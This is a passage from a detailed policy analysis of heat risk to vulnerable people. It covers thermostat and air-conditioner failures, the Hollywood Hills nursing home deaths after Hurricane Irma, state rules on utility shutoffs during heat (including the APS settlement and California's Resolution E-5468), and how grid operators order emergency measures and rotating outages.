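Local control can also fail. In January 2016, a faulty software update drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats, which shut down and left homes without heating. In July, the same fault would have stopped the cooling. Manufacturers should therefore avoid updating thermostats during heat waves, except to fix an urgent fault.

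A thermostat may also stop communicating because the home has lost power. The utility can check by contacting the electricity meter, which usually communicates over a separate network. If the meter responds normally, the problem is probably the home's internet connection or the thermostat company's servers. Under EPRI's specification, the thermostat resumes normal operation when power returns instead of continuing the interrupted event.

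### An air conditioner that stops cooling

Software defaults can't restore cooling when a compressor breaks, and the thermostat may not reveal the fault. Its data show when it has signaled the air conditioner to run, but not whether cold air is coming out. In EPRI's laboratory test, the thermostat reported a power draw of 2,200 watts whenever the system ran, because the manufacturer had programmed in a market average. The actual draw was about 1,150 watts. The thermostat would probably have reported the same 2,200 watts if the air conditioner had been broken.

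Room temperature is better evidence of whether the cooling is working. If the room keeps warming after an hour of continuous cooling, the air conditioner may be broken or too small, and the resident is in danger either way.

### Twelve deaths across the street from a hospital

People can fail to act even when everyone knows the cooling has stopped. The Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home near Miami, lost its air conditioning when Hurricane Irma struck Florida on September 10, 2017. The Christian Science Monitor's *Alarming lesson in Florida for future disaster preparedness* reports the home's statement that the storm had knocked out the transformer supplying the air conditioning. Healthcare Facilities Today describes a letter in which the home's lawyer said the building's main power stayed on throughout. Anyone who checked only whether the building had electricity could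 have missed the problem.

Nursing home staff used fans, cold towels and ice after the air conditioner failed, according to KFF Health News' *8 Dead At Nursing Home Where Air Conditioner Failed*. The pedestal-fan trial found that fans give little protection in a very hot room.

The home and the state disagree about the calls for help. The lawyer wrote that staff repeatedly called the electricity company, the state health agency and Governor Rick Scott to get the air conditioning restored. According to Purtill, Scott's office replied that the home never reported patients in danger or a need to evacuate, and that state advisers had told managers several times to call 911 if that happened. Both accounts could be true, since staff could have asked for the air conditioning to be restored without reporting that patients were in danger.

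Residents began dying on September 13. The city's police chief said in WGBH's *When Irma Arrived, Most Florida Health Care Facilities Were Ready* (2017) that the second floor was extremely hot and some patients were already dead when emergency crews arrived. Memorial Regional Hospital, across the street, had power and a working emergency room. According to a report archived by News Sniffer, hospital staff measured one 84-year-old woman's temperature at 41.9°C (107°F), the fourth-highest reading among the home's residents that morning.

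Crews evacuated 141 residents. Eight people died that day, and the toll reached twelve, according to the Miami Herald's *8 dead, others evacuated at Hollywood nursing home without power after Irma* (2017). The medical examiner named heat exposure as the primary cause of many of the deaths. A federal correction, *Erratum* (2019), gives a higher count of fourteen heat-related deaths at one unnamed Florida nursing home, almost certainly this one.

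### Florida's backup-power rule

Florida responded by requiring nursing homes and assisted-living facilities to have enough backup power for cooling to keep indoor temperatures at or below 81°F (27.2°C) for at least 96 hours. That is much better than conditions at Hollywood Hills, but still about 1°C above the 26°C limit for people at high risk. Four days at 81°F would add about 115 degree-hours above that limit.

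Facilities had to comply by January 1, 2019. *Keeping Cool in Florida Assisted Living Communities* (June, Dobbs and colleagues, 2019) reports that cost and supply problems delayed the work, particularly at small, independent facilities. The legislature initially estimated that nursing homes would spend $121 million over five years. That is about $1,800 for each of the roughly 67,000 residents in the state's nursing homes when Irma struck.

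Evidence published after the rule supports it but does not prove that it saves lives. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) compared 27,892 residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power after Irma with 26,203 residents of homes that did not. In homes that lost power, the odds of dying were 25% higher within seven days (margin of error 5% to 48%) and 12% higher within 30 days.

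The study did not measure indoor temperatures and had no data on how long most outages lasted. Residents of the homes that lost power were slightly older and more disabled. The main analysis adjusted for each home's size, ownership, quality rating and rural location, but not for residents' age or disability, so these differences may explain part of the result. Hospital admissions rose only among residents aged 65 to 74. Skarha and colleagues ask whether homes sent younger residents to hospital first, although older residents may have been in more danger.

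In interviews, nursing-home administrators credited generators with keeping residents safe during a power loss. Such interviews are weaker evidence than a comparison of deaths before and after the rule. Research on earlier hurricanes also supports backup cooling, because it found that nursing-home residents who evacuated were more likely to die than those who stayed. In 2021, twelve residents died after seven nursing homes evacuated to a warehouse because of Hurricane Ida. Moving frail people is dangerous if the destination is unsuitable, so homes need to choose and prepare a suitable one in advance.

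### A named person and a deadline

An alarm protects someone only if a named person has to act on it by a set time. At Hollywood Hills, staff and officials knew for days that the air conditioning had failed. A rule could have required the nurse in charge to move residents across the street once a room had been above 31°C (88°F) for an hour, without waiting for a repair or for the state to assess the danger.

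For a home, the warming equation gives the time available before the room reaches Health Canada's critical threshold of 31°C:

time = τ × ln[(T_eq − T) / (T_eq − 31)]

T is the room's temperature when the alarm goes off. If the cooling has failed completely on a 38°C day, the light example home takes about 1 hour and 52 minutes to warm from 26 to 31°C, and the heavy one takes 7.5 hours. A utility that doesn't know how quickly a home warms should use the shorter time. This schedule would fit within it:

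| Time after the alarm | Who acts | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Software | End the event; alert the resident, their chosen contact and the operator on duty |
| Within 10 minutes | Operator on duty | Call the resident and get a temperature reading |
| Within 30 minutes | Operator on duty | If nobody answers or the room is still warming, send a visitor |
| Within 90 minutes | Visitor | Restore cooling or take the person somewhere cool |

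If a person is confused, faints or is hard to wake, whoever notices should call emergency services at once. The operator should stay on shift until someone else has accepted responsibility for every open case.

A large failure could overwhelm this system. If a cloud outage stopped the thermostats of 8,000 people at high risk from sending data, five-minute calls to all of them would take about 667 staff hours. Automated calls could reach most people sooner and ask them to press a key if their home is cool. Staff could then focus on those who did not answer or said they needed help.

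### Calls, visits and cooling centers

The evidence for welfare calls and visits is mostly indirect. Skarha and colleagues cite a study of Chicago's 1995 heat wave in which people who were bedbound, unable to care for themselves or living alone were more likely to die, and people with access to air conditioning were less likely to. These findings help identify whom to visit, but they don't show how many deaths a visit prevents.

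A phone call is quick and inexpensive, but people who don't notice the heat may wrongly say they are fine when asked "Are you all right?" The caller should instead ask for the thermostat reading, whether the air feels cold at the vent, and whether anyone else is there. A visitor can measure the bedroom temperature, spot confusion and press the override button. Since medical registers miss most people at risk, the utility should also call any home with a temperature alarm, even if it is not on a register.

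A cooling center, a public building where people can escape the heat, helps only those who can reach it. People who go may be healthier and more mobile than those who stay at home, so comparing the two groups could exaggerate the center's benefit. A bedbound person needs transport, help on arrival and somewhere to sleep. The center also needs its own backup power and has to stay open overnight, when homes may still be too hot.

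## Stopping shutoffs for unpaid bills during heat

A shutoff for an unpaid bill is easier to prevent than a broken air conditioner because the utility chooses the day. The grid may have plenty of power and the air conditioner may work, so the home gets hot only because the utility sends a shutoff command. A rule or an employee can delay that command until the weather is safer.

### From a missed payment to a disconnected home

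Details vary by company, but most shutoffs follow the same path.

| Step | What the company does | What can stop the shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bill passes its due date | Marks the account overdue and sends a reminder | Payment, a payment plan or help with the bill |
| 2. The warning period begins | Sends notices by letter, phone, email or text | The customer's reply, or a relative who receives a copy |
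| 3. The account joins the day's shutoff list | Selects accounts whose debts are old and large enough | A minimum debt, a medical or age flag, or a seasonal ban |
| 4. The company checks the weather | Compares a forecast or official warning with the heat trigger | A heat trigger that applies to that address |
| 5. The command goes out | Opens the switch in the meter | An employee who cancels it, or software that refuses to send it |
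| 6. The home has no power | Waits for payment or an agreement | A rule that requires reconnection in hot weather |

The first two steps can take weeks, as at Xcel in Minnesota, and the fifth takes moments. Most heat rules apply at the fourth step. Southern California Edison's *Joint Investor-Owned Utilities (IOUs) Advice Letter to Propose Region-Specific Heat Risk Protections* (2025) describes how California's three large electric companies each carry out that check differently.

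Edison's software downloads a seven-day government forecast each morning, looks up the highs and lows for each city, and writes "no cut" dates into customers' records. Staff then do further checks and remove the protected customers from that day's shutoff list. PG&E's software posts the forecast on an internal web page that lists cities expected to be too hot or too cold, and operations teams check the page before disconnecting anyone. San Diego Gas & Electric divides its territory into 241 small areas and reviews a weather report every day.

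All three systems depend on daily routines that can fail. An employee might overlook a city on the list, or a forecast file might not arrive. If the software can shut off any account that lacks a "no cut" date, a missing file leads it to treat a dangerous day as an ordinary one. A safer design would refuse to send a disconnect command unless the account had a "safe to disconnect" entry from that morning, so a missing forecast would at worst delay debt collection by a day.

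Prepaid service removes most of these steps. The customer buys credit in advance, and the company deducts the cost of electricity as the household uses it. When the credit runs out, the company can disconnect the household within a day or so, after a text message or app alert. This leaves little time for the customer to arrange a payment plan or for a relative to notice.

Prepaid credit also runs out faster in hot weather. If the air conditioner in the example home runs at 3 kW for five hours a day, it costs $2.10 a day at 14 cents per kWh, and $20 of credit covers more than nine days of cooling. At 16 hours a day, it costs $6.72, and the same credit lasts about three days. A prepaid balance is therefore most likely to reach zero in the middle of a heat wave. The software needs to check the weather each time a balance runs out, not just when staff prepare a list.

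### Two deaths in Sun City West

Arizona adopted its shutoff rules in response to one death, but they did not prevent a shutoff before a second death. Stephanie Pullman, 72, died in September 2018 after Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electric company, cut off her power. Phoenix New Times (2026) reports that she lived in Sun City West, near Phoenix, owed the company only a few dollars and died on a 105°F (41°C) day. Some later accounts wrongly date her death to 2024.

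The following year the state's utility regulator banned summer shutoffs under an emergency rule. Under its permanent rules (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026), a company can either stop all residential shutoffs for unpaid bills from June 1 to October 15 or suspend them whenever the forecast is above 95°F (35°C). APS chose the fixed dates, which cover September, when Pullman died, but not May, when Phoenix can already be very hot.

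APS also had a voluntary policy of pausing shutoffs at 95°F outside the summer season. It ended that policy on May 10, 2024. Three days later it remotely disconnected Katherine Korman, an 82-year-old customer in Sun City West, on a day that reached about 99°F (37°C). Temperatures reached 102°F (39°C) in the following days, according to ABC15 (2025). Korman was found dead at home on May 19, with the power still off.

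Korman was more than three months behind on her bill, and the medical examiner said heat was a factor in her death, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *APS settles with Arizona AG, make reforms after Sun City heath-related death*. APS said it had tried to reach her ten times by phone, email, door hanger and monthly bill, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Arizona utility agrees not to cut off power for nonpayment*. Even ten messages may fail if they all go to one person who is ill, confused or overwhelmed by debt.

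Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, investigated APS under the state's consumer fraud law and announced a $7 million settlement in April 2026. Mayes alleged that APS had broken the law by dropping the 95°F policy and by failing to tell customers like Korman about cheaper rate plans. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Secures $7 Million Settlement with APS* sets out the terms:

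- APS must stop shutoffs outside the summer season whenever the next day's forecast reaches 95°F, and keep its summer ban.
- It must send overdue and disconnection notices by text message, and let a customer name another person who will receive them too.
- It must pay $2.75 million to a state consumer fund and provide $1 million for customer assistance, including at least $800,000 in credits for customers facing shutoff before September 1, 2026.
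- It must spend more than $3 million on better notices and outreach, and its shareholders must cover all the payments.

APS denied wrongdoing and said its policies already met or exceeded legal requirements. *APS settles with attorney general over alleged heat-related death* (Priest and Riley, 2026) reports that the regulator said it had investigated and found no rule violation. That finding is consistent with the rule, which allowed a company on the calendar option to disconnect people in May. The attorney general's case concerned consumer fraud, so it did not depend on a breach of the shutoff rule.

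The legal action did not determine why Korman died. The timing and the medical examiner's statement make it likely that losing power contributed, but they cannot show that she would have survived with it on. The case for changing the rule doesn't depend on the answer, because a company should not cut off an 82-year-old's cooling at 99°F, whether or not she survives.

The settlement binds only APS. APS must encourage other utilities to adopt similar policies, but in June 2026 Tucson Electric Power and UNS Electric were still using the calendar option. Their regulator's rule would let them disconnect a customer on a 99°F day in May.

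### What triggers a ban

The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws to Prevent Utility Shutoffs During Extreme Heat* lists three common kinds of trigger, and California is adding a fourth.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | New Jersey, June 15 to August 31, for eligible customers | Protects people day and night and needs no forecast | Misses heat outside the season |
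| Forecast temperature or heat index | Colorado, 95°F; New York, a heat index of 90°F | Works in any month and is easy to check | Uses the same number in places with different climates |
| Official warning | Georgia and Minnesota, when the National Weather Service issues certain heat alerts | Can reflect humidity, hot nights and local conditions | Depends on each weather office's criteria and judgment |
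| Health index | California, using CalHeatScore | Ties the ban to local emergency visits | Needs good health data and a reliable data feed |

The table applies these rules to Korman's shutoff, assuming that the forecast for May 13, 2024, matched the actual high of about 99°F.

| Rule | Result on May 13, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Arizona's calendar option | Shutoff allowed |
| New Jersey's calendar | Shutoff allowed |
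| Missouri, 95°F but only from June to September | Shutoff allowed |
| A 100°F rule that considers only that day | Shutoff allowed |
| Arizona's other option and Colorado, 95°F | Shutoff blocked |
| Illinois and California's interim rule, 90°F | Shutoff blocked |
| Nevada, for a household with someone 62 or over | Blocked under the northern threshold of 95°F; allowed under the southern one of 103°F for most homes |
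| Delaware, a heat index of 95°F | Probably allowed in dry desert air |
| Texas, a heat advisory | Blocked only if an advisory was in force that day or shortly before |

Missouri sets a good threshold for forecast heat, but its rule applies only on summer dates, so it gives no protection on a 99°F day in May. Nevada sets a higher threshold in its hotter south, presumably because people there are more used to heat. As with the indoor limit, that is a poor assumption for people who depend on air conditioning.

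The heat index can also understate the danger in a desert, because a house without cooling warms with the outside air temperature. At 99°F and 10% relative humidity, the heat index is only about 93°F (34°C). Delaware's threshold would allow a shutoff in those conditions, while New York's would block it. Maryland avoids this problem by suspending shutoffs when either the temperature or the heat index reaches 95°F.

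California's earlier rule was more protective than a simple 100°F limit because it also covered the forecast for the next three days. It would have blocked the shutoff if the May 13 forecast had shown the later 102°F heat arriving by May 16, but not if the heat was due after that. Korman could therefore have been without power during the same hot spell under either version, depending on a difference of a day or two in the forecast.

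Even a 90°F threshold allows shutoffs on days that can make a home unsafe. Suppose the outdoor temperature averages 28°C (82°F) over a day and night, with a high of 88°F, and that sun and people add only 1 kW of heat because the appliances are off. By the warming equation, the example home's average temperature would settle at about 30°C (86°F), which adds up to at least 96 degree-hours a day above the 26°C limit for people at high risk.

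No state's air-temperature threshold would block a shutoff on that day. Days like it accounted for most heat deaths among older people during Japan's electricity-saving campaign. Losing all power is different from using less air conditioning, but the comparison supports banning shutoffs all summer rather than only on the hottest days. Adding a temperature trigger for spring and autumn, as APS now must, covers hot days outside the summer ban.

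### When the power is already off

Most heat rules stop a company from disconnecting customers but do not make it reconnect those it has already disconnected. If a company disconnects a household on a mild Monday and a heat wave starts on Friday, the household can go without power for the whole heat wave without the company breaking the rule. In most states the ban lasts only for the day that meets the heat trigger, so the company can disconnect people as soon as the heat eases.

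A few states also have rules for reconnecting customers who have already been disconnected. In Washington, a disconnected customer can ask for reconnection on a day with a heat alert, and the company must promptly make a reasonable attempt to restore power. The company can first require a repayment plan, but the payments cannot exceed 6% of the customer's monthly income. Oregon provides for reconnection on request if the company disconnected the customer in the week before the heat event. Wisconsin requires an attempt to reconnect if the customer reports that the heat and loss of power could threaten someone's health or life.

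These rules depend on customers making a call, perhaps when they are already ill from the heat and their phone battery is low. New Jersey places less of the burden on customers by requiring companies to restore power to eligible customers, without a reconnection fee, when its summer season begins on June 15.

Remote meters make it practical to reconnect people automatically when a ban on shutoffs during heat begins, because the utility knows which accounts it has disconnected and can restore power without a visit. It would need to warn residents first, since a stove or heater left on could start a fire when power returns. Staff would also have to follow up on reconnection commands that fail. No published trial shows how many illnesses automatic reconnection prevents, but it would help people who were disconnected before the ban began.

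### California's Resolution E-5468

California's large electric companies had to suspend shutoffs when the forecast for the next 72 hours exceeded 100°F (38°C). In June 2025 the state's utilities commission decided that this was not enough and ordered the companies to propose better protections, to take effect by May 1, 2026. The companies missed the deadline. At the end of May, *Emergency Motion of the Joint Consumer Advocates to Modify Weather-Related Disconnection Protections* (Goodson, Ashford and colleagues, 2026) asked the commission to lower the threshold to 90°F (32°C) immediately.

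They mainly argued that 100°F doesn't account for how much the state's climate varies. California's own climate tool defines extreme heat relative to local history, and its threshold is below 100°F in 41 of the 58 counties. It is 76.8°F (25°C) in Del Norte County, on the northern coast. The threshold can also vary widely within a county. In San Luis Obispo County, it is 85°F (29°C) in coastal Morro Bay and 103.3°F (40°C) in inland Paso Robles.

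The commission largely agreed. It approved the new rule on July 16, 2026, by four votes to none, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Results of Commission Meeting* (2026) records. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5468* (2026) makes two changes:

1. The companies had to start using a 90°F threshold immediately.
2. Within six months, they must switch to Level 2 of CalHeatScore, a state index of heat risk. The 90°F threshold then becomes a fallback for times when the index is unavailable.

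#### How CalHeatScore works

A state health agency built CalHeatScore under a 2022 law. It gives a forecast score from 0 to 4, based on how far emergency-department visits for heat illness are expected to rise above their normal rate. The forecast starts with each day's highest apparent temperature, or heat index, and uses a statistical model that links past apparent temperatures in each zip code to those visits.

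The California Public Utilities Commission gives these figures for one sample zip code:

| Level | Apparent temperature in the sample zip code | Rise in heat-related emergency visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85–94°F (29–34°C) | Up to 33% |
| 2 | 94–98°F (34–37°C) | 33–66% |
| 3 | 98–101°F (37–38°C) | 67–100% |
| 4 | Above 102°F (39°C) | 200% |

The same level can begin at a lower temperature in a cool coastal town, where people have had less chance to adapt to heat and fewer homes have air conditioning. The score therefore suits California better than a single statewide temperature threshold.

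However, the score has two limitations, which are both reasons to set a low threshold for stopping shutoffs. Visits recorded as heat illness miss many of the people heat harms. Most people in the data also had electricity, so a day that causes few emergency visits across a zip code could still be dangerous in an apartment without a working fan or refrigerator.

#### Level 2 or Level 3

The companies proposed Level 3, arguing that it marks a significant health risk and that Level 2 would suspend shutoffs too often and add to unpaid bills without enough benefit to health. The commission replied that Level 3 was no lower than the old 100°F threshold and so did not meet its order to strengthen the rule.

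The evidence does not fully support that reply. The comparison comes from one sample zip code, and the thresholds are meant to vary by location, so Level 3 might begin well below 100°F in Morro Bay. But the companies had offered no analysis to support their choice, even after consumer groups asked for it. CalHeatScore launched only in 2025, so nobody had several years of scores to compare the two levels.

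One group on the consumer side was also cautious, and supported starting at Level 3 while collecting data on how Level 2 would differ. The commission chose Level 2, which is better for health. With so little data, the choice depended on which error would be worse. If Level 2 is too strict, companies collect some debts later, but if Level 3 is too lenient, people lose power on days when heat-related emergency visits are already up by as much as two-thirds.

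The switch could still weaken protection in some places. In the sample zip code, Level 2 begins at an apparent temperature of about 94°F. The interim rule suspends shutoffs there at 90°F, but once the index replaces that rule, a company could disconnect people on some days between those temperatures. The risk is greatest in dry inland areas, where the apparent temperature can be below the air temperature. The companies opposed combining the score with a permanent temperature limit, arguing that it would defeat the purpose of regional thresholds. Suspending shutoffs when either measure is high would be safer, and the companies will need to maintain both anyway.

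#### The 72-hour look-ahead

The companies must check today's forecast and those for the next three days. If any of the four meets the trigger, they cannot disconnect customers in that area today. For example, suppose Thursday will be the only hot day of the week:

| Day | Forecast high | Shutoffs under a 90°F trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 84°F (29°C) | Allowed |
| Monday | 85°F (29°C) | Blocked, because Thursday is within three days |
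| Tuesday | 87°F (31°C) | Blocked |
| Wednesday | 89°F (32°C) | Blocked |
| Thursday | 93°F (34°C) | Blocked |
| Friday | 86°F (30°C) | Allowed, if the next three days are mild |

One hot day therefore stops shutoffs for four days, and a five-day heat wave stops them for eight. The companies say the look-ahead has roughly doubled the number of protected days in the past. It gives households some time to find the money before the heat arrives. It doesn't help a customer disconnected on Sunday who still has no power when the heat arrives on Thursday, but a duty to reconnect would.

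#### The six-month deadline

The formal order says that the switch to Level 2 "shall occur" by January 16, 2027, six months after the vote, but the commission's discussion says only that the companies must begin it by then. The order should take precedence, but a company running late could try to rely on the discussion's looser wording.

Most of the work is connecting old systems to new data. PG&E has to match its cities to zip codes and rebuild the web page its staff consult. Edison has to replace a partly manual process. The state opened CalHeatScore's automatic data feed on May 21, 2026, and the companies estimated that they would need four to six months from then. All three companies told CalMatters in July that they were prepared to comply, according to LAist's *California restricts utility shutoffs as dangerous heat ripples across state*.

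Because the deadline is in January, the new trigger will get its first serious test in the spring or summer of 2027. Before then, each company could run its software on data from the hottest days of 2026 and check that it would have protected every affected zip code. The company should also disconnect the data feed during a test and confirm that the 90°F fallback takes over.

### Who pays for the delay

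A household still owes its unpaid bills when a shutoff is suspended, and may owe more by the time the ban ends because it keeps using electricity. A customer who pays nothing toward $200 monthly bills during Arizona's four-and-a-half-month season would owe another $900 by mid-October. Arizona's rule waives late fees and interest for that period and lets customers pay in installments. The regulator still warns people to pay what they can each month, because a large debt in autumn can lead to a shutoff after the ban ends.

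Companies can usually recover unpaid bills from their other customers, so the debate over the cost of a ban is partly about fairness. Nick Myers, who now chairs the Arizona regulator, has said he refuses to make utilities supply people who don't pay. In California, the commission's independent Public Advocates Office supported a lower temperature threshold but warned of higher costs for everyone. In comments attached to Southern California Edison's filing, the office estimated that lowering the threshold from 100°F to 95°F would count an average of 15 more days as hot in the climate zones it examined.

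Nobody in the California dispute put a dollar figure on the additional debt, but a rough calculation suggests its scale. The state's three large companies disconnected customers more than 422,000 times in 2025, about a third more than in 2024, according to The Utility Reform Network's *California Strengthens Protections Against Disconnections During Extreme Heat*. If the look-ahead turns the 15 additional hot days into 30 consecutive protected days, and shutoffs are spread evenly over the year, about 35,000 shutoffs would be delayed by an average of 15 days. At $8 of electricity a day, that adds about $4 million in unpaid bills, some of which customers would later pay.

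The true cost could be higher because the new threshold is 90°F rather than 95°F, and shutoffs may be more common in summer. Some customers also pay only when they face disconnection, so a long ban might lead them to wait. The calculation leaves out this effect, which could add more to the cost than the electricity used during the delay. The commission now requires the companies to report the effect on unpaid bills each year, which should give a better estimate.

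Changing the threshold itself costs very little, because companies already check forecasts every day and would only need to change a number to lower it from 100°F to 90°F. The consumer groups put the cost at close to zero, and the companies had listed a lower threshold as their quickest and cheapest option. Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric also expected CalHeatScore to add minimal costs.

Bill assistance and affordable payment plans address debt more directly than shutoffs in hot weather do. Disconnecting a household that can't afford a high summer bill doesn't help it pay. A better policy is for the power company to contact the household when the shutoff ban begins and offer an affordable plan that spreads the debt over the cooler months. This helps the company collect more of what it is owed and reduces the number of homes it disconnects when the ban ends.

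### How many states have heat rules

Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had statewide rules restricting shutoffs for unpaid bills during heat by May 31, 2026, according to the Network for Public Health Law. All but six states have such rules for cold weather. The count of heat rules depends on what qualifies as one, and the Network's definition is fairly broad.

| Included in the 25 | Why another count might leave it out |
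|---|---|
| Michigan | The state tells utilities to write their own hot-weather criteria and sets no trigger |
| Arkansas | The rule covers only people who are 65 or over or have a disability |
| Indiana | The rule covers only customers who qualify and have applied for heating assistance |
| New Jersey | The rule covers people in certain assistance programs or who certify that they can't pay |

Without those four, 21 states have a defined trigger that applies to residential customers in general. The Network also excludes orders that apply to a single company, so a list that includes them would be longer. Lists from before March 2026 would omit New York, which adopted its statewide rule that month.

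The number of states with a rule is also a poor measure of how many homes are safe. Arizona is among the 25, but its rule allowed the company to disconnect Korman. State rules may cover only companies that the utility commission regulates, leaving city-owned utilities and cooperatives to set their own policies. New York protects people in urban heat islands for two additional days, but it had not finished defining a heat island when the Network compiled its list.

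Other countries have similar gaps. Australia's National Energy Retail Rules, which apply in most states, forbid companies from disconnecting homes during an extreme weather event. Each state decides what counts as such an event, so protection during heat can differ between states.

France bans shutoffs for unpaid bills from November 1 to March 31, so the ban does not cover summer heat waves. But in 2022 its largest supplier, EDF, replaced shutoffs with a power limit of 1 kilovolt-ampere, or roughly 1 kilowatt. That is enough for lights, a refrigerator and a fan, but not for the 3-kilowatt air conditioner in the example home.

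A small air conditioner drawing 0.7 kW could run within that limit and leave 0.3 kW for everything else. If it were as efficient as the larger unit, it would keep the example home at an average of about 26.4°C (80°F) on a day averaging 28°C outdoors, compared with 30°C with no power. It would be far too weak on a 38°C afternoon, so a power limit cannot replace a ban on shutoffs in extreme heat. But the limit would be a safer way to press for payment on the warm days when most American rules still allow a company to cut the power completely.

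## Deciding whose power to cut when supply runs short

A utility can wait for cooler weather to collect a debt, but a grid operator in an emergency may have only half an hour to reduce demand. Rotating outages are the last resort. Earlier measures affect how many homes lose power, and lists that utilities draw up in advance largely determine which ones.

### The order of emergency measures

Details vary by region, but grid operators generally ask for help before they compel anyone. The table shows how far California's operator went on September 6, 2022, the worst day of a ten-day heat wave. Most of the times listed come from *Preliminary Analysis of California's Resiliency During the September 2022 Heat Wave* (2022), a review by the state's Public Advocates Office (Cal Advocates).

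| Measure | How it works | September 6, 2022 | Main danger to a frail person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public appeal | The operator asks everyone to use less | In force from 4 to 9 p.m., for the seventh day running | Turning off the cooling out of a sense of duty |
| Paid reductions by large users | Factories and offices cut back under contract | From 4 p.m. | Usually little |
| Thermostat events | Utilities raise setpoints in enrolled homes | From 4 p.m. | A hot home whose resident does not override |
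| Reserves | Emergency generators start, and the operator draws on capacity it keeps for breakdowns | Backup generation available from 4 p.m. | None directly |
| Rotating outages | Utilities disconnect circuits in turn | Utilities prepared at 5:17 p.m., but the operator ordered none | Loss of all power |

Several measures can start together, as they did that afternoon. A federal order let the operator run certain emergency generators in a serious shortage or a transmission emergency, but only after it had used all other reasonably available resources (Federal Register, 2022).

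A misunderstood alert can cause an outage by itself. California had recently changed its alert system so that the top level meant utilities should prepare for cuts, instead of implying that cuts were under way. At 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher for a group of municipal utilities misread the new alert and ordered six cities to drop 46 megawatts, or about 15,000 homes at 3 kilowatts each. Most homes had power again within the hour. Utilities could prevent this mistake by refusing to cut any circuit without an explicit order that states the number of megawatts.

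### What the emergency text achieved

At 5:45 p.m. the state asked people by emergency text to save electricity. Demand fell at once, but estimates of the effect vary because they measure different things.

| Source | Reduction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| RTO Insider's *CAISO Reports on Summer Heat Wave Performance* | 2,385 MW | Fall in total demand in the 20 minutes after the text |
| Bautista Alderete (2022), in *September Heatwave Analysis* | Up to 1,500 MW | Combined effect of paid reductions and conservation |
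| Shimada and Meier | Almost 1,100 MW, or 2.2% | Demand an hour after the text, compared with the forecast |
| Anderson and colleagues | 800–1,300 MW | Effect of the appeals on peak demand, scaled up from thermostat data |

The first figure probably overstates the text's effect, because demand had already peaked at 4:55 p.m. and could have fallen somewhat anyway. Comparing demand with the forecast is better, though forecasts can also be wrong. A reduction of 1,100 megawatts equals the demand of about 370,000 homes at 3 kilowatts each.

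It is less certain that the text alone prevented outages. Reserves fell as low as 6.2% of demand, just above the required 6%, but Bautista Alderete, an official at the grid operator, also credits extra generating capacity, better coordination and milder weather elsewhere in the West. Net imports exceeded 6,000 megawatts at the most critical times. Anderson and colleagues value the benefit of the appeals at $69.8 million, mostly from avoided outages.

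Avoiding rotating outages is only part of protecting people from heat. Even with the grid intact, the heat wave killed almost 400 people, according to a state estimate that Shimada and Meier cite. Overloaded local equipment also cut power to about 50,000 customers of one utility on September 7.

#### Cooling at 110°F

Shimada and Meier also found in their thermostat data that cooling demand did not level off in extreme heat. When it was 90–95°F (32–35°C) outside, air conditioners ran 15 minutes more per hour than when it was below 60°F (16°C). At 110°F (43°C) or above, they ran 23 minutes more. Residents had mostly stopped changing their setpoints by 90°F, so the air conditioners were running longer to hold the same temperature.

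About a fifth of the air conditioners ran without stopping at 110°F. Shimada and Meier conclude that most homes had spare capacity. Those homes could use more cooling in a hotter heat wave, but that would raise demand further. The fifth of homes without spare capacity need the most attention after an outage because they recover slowly.

#### Do public appeals work?

The two thermostat studies appear to disagree about how well the text message worked. Shimada and Meier compared counties that received it with similar places that did not. They found that cooling fell by 2.4 minutes per hour but returned to normal within two hours, a response they call minimal. Anderson and colleagues compared California with neighboring states and found that, in homes outside automated programs, cooling fell by up to 3 minutes per hour after the text. They conclude that it worked.

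The two studies measured similar effects. Three minutes less cooling per hour saves only 0.15 kilowatts in a home with a 3-kilowatt air conditioner, but would save 1,200 megawatts across eight million such homes. The dispute is partly about whether homes without smart thermostats responded the same way, which neither study measured. Shimada and Meier also had to discard most homes in the hot counties to find good matches, leaving 944 homes that got the text and 432 that did not.

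Ordinary appeals had a weaker effect that faded with repetition. In the first six days, they raised setpoints by an average of 0.04°F, and Anderson and colleagues saw people losing interest by the third day. Automated programs achieved a far larger reduction per home, but supplied less than a tenth of the total because few homes had enrolled. An emergency text could also become less effective if officials used it every summer. The grid operator's president called it "a tool of absolute last resort", according to the Los Angeles Times article *A text asked millions of Californians to save energy* (2022).

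Evidence from winter also favors phone alerts. Brewer and Crozier (2025), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, studied a gas shortage in Michigan during extreme cold in January 2019. Emails and social media posts asking people to lower their heating persuaded almost nobody. After a phone alert asked for 65°F (18°C), the share of homes at or below that setting rose by as much as 20 percentage points, and thermostat settings fell by 1.1°F on average. People may respond differently in summer, when saving energy means a hotter room.

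The Michigan study also found that homes already below 65°F responded less. This suggests that a summer appeal should include a specific temperature, so that people who already keep their homes that warm know they have done enough. California's routine appeals recommend 78°F (25.6°C) "or higher". 78°F is just below the 26°C limit for people at high risk, but the appeals set no maximum. The emergency text gave no temperature, and the phrase "if health allows" helped only people who knew they were at risk. A safer message would tell homes with anyone aged 60 or over to keep their cooling on, and tell everyone else not to go above 82°F (27.8°C).

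### How a utility picks the circuits

If appeals and paid reductions fall short, the utility cuts power in a planned order. Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) describes the normal procedure in Louisiana. Each year the utility classifies its feeders, or neighborhood lines, by how important their customers are to public safety. In a shortage, it first calls on businesses that accept interruptions in return for lower rates, if there is time to notify them. Software then disconnects feeders, starting with the least critical, and rotates the outage among them. If the software can't be used, an operator chooses by hand.

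Critical customers typically include hospitals, emergency services and waterworks. Every exemption means more time without power for the other circuits. Suppose a utility supplies 3,000 megawatts, 1,200 of them through exempt circuits, and has to cut 300. It can divide the remaining 1,800 into six groups of 300 and cut power to each for one hour in six. If the exempt circuits carried 2,100 megawatts, there would be only three groups, and each would lose power for one hour in three.

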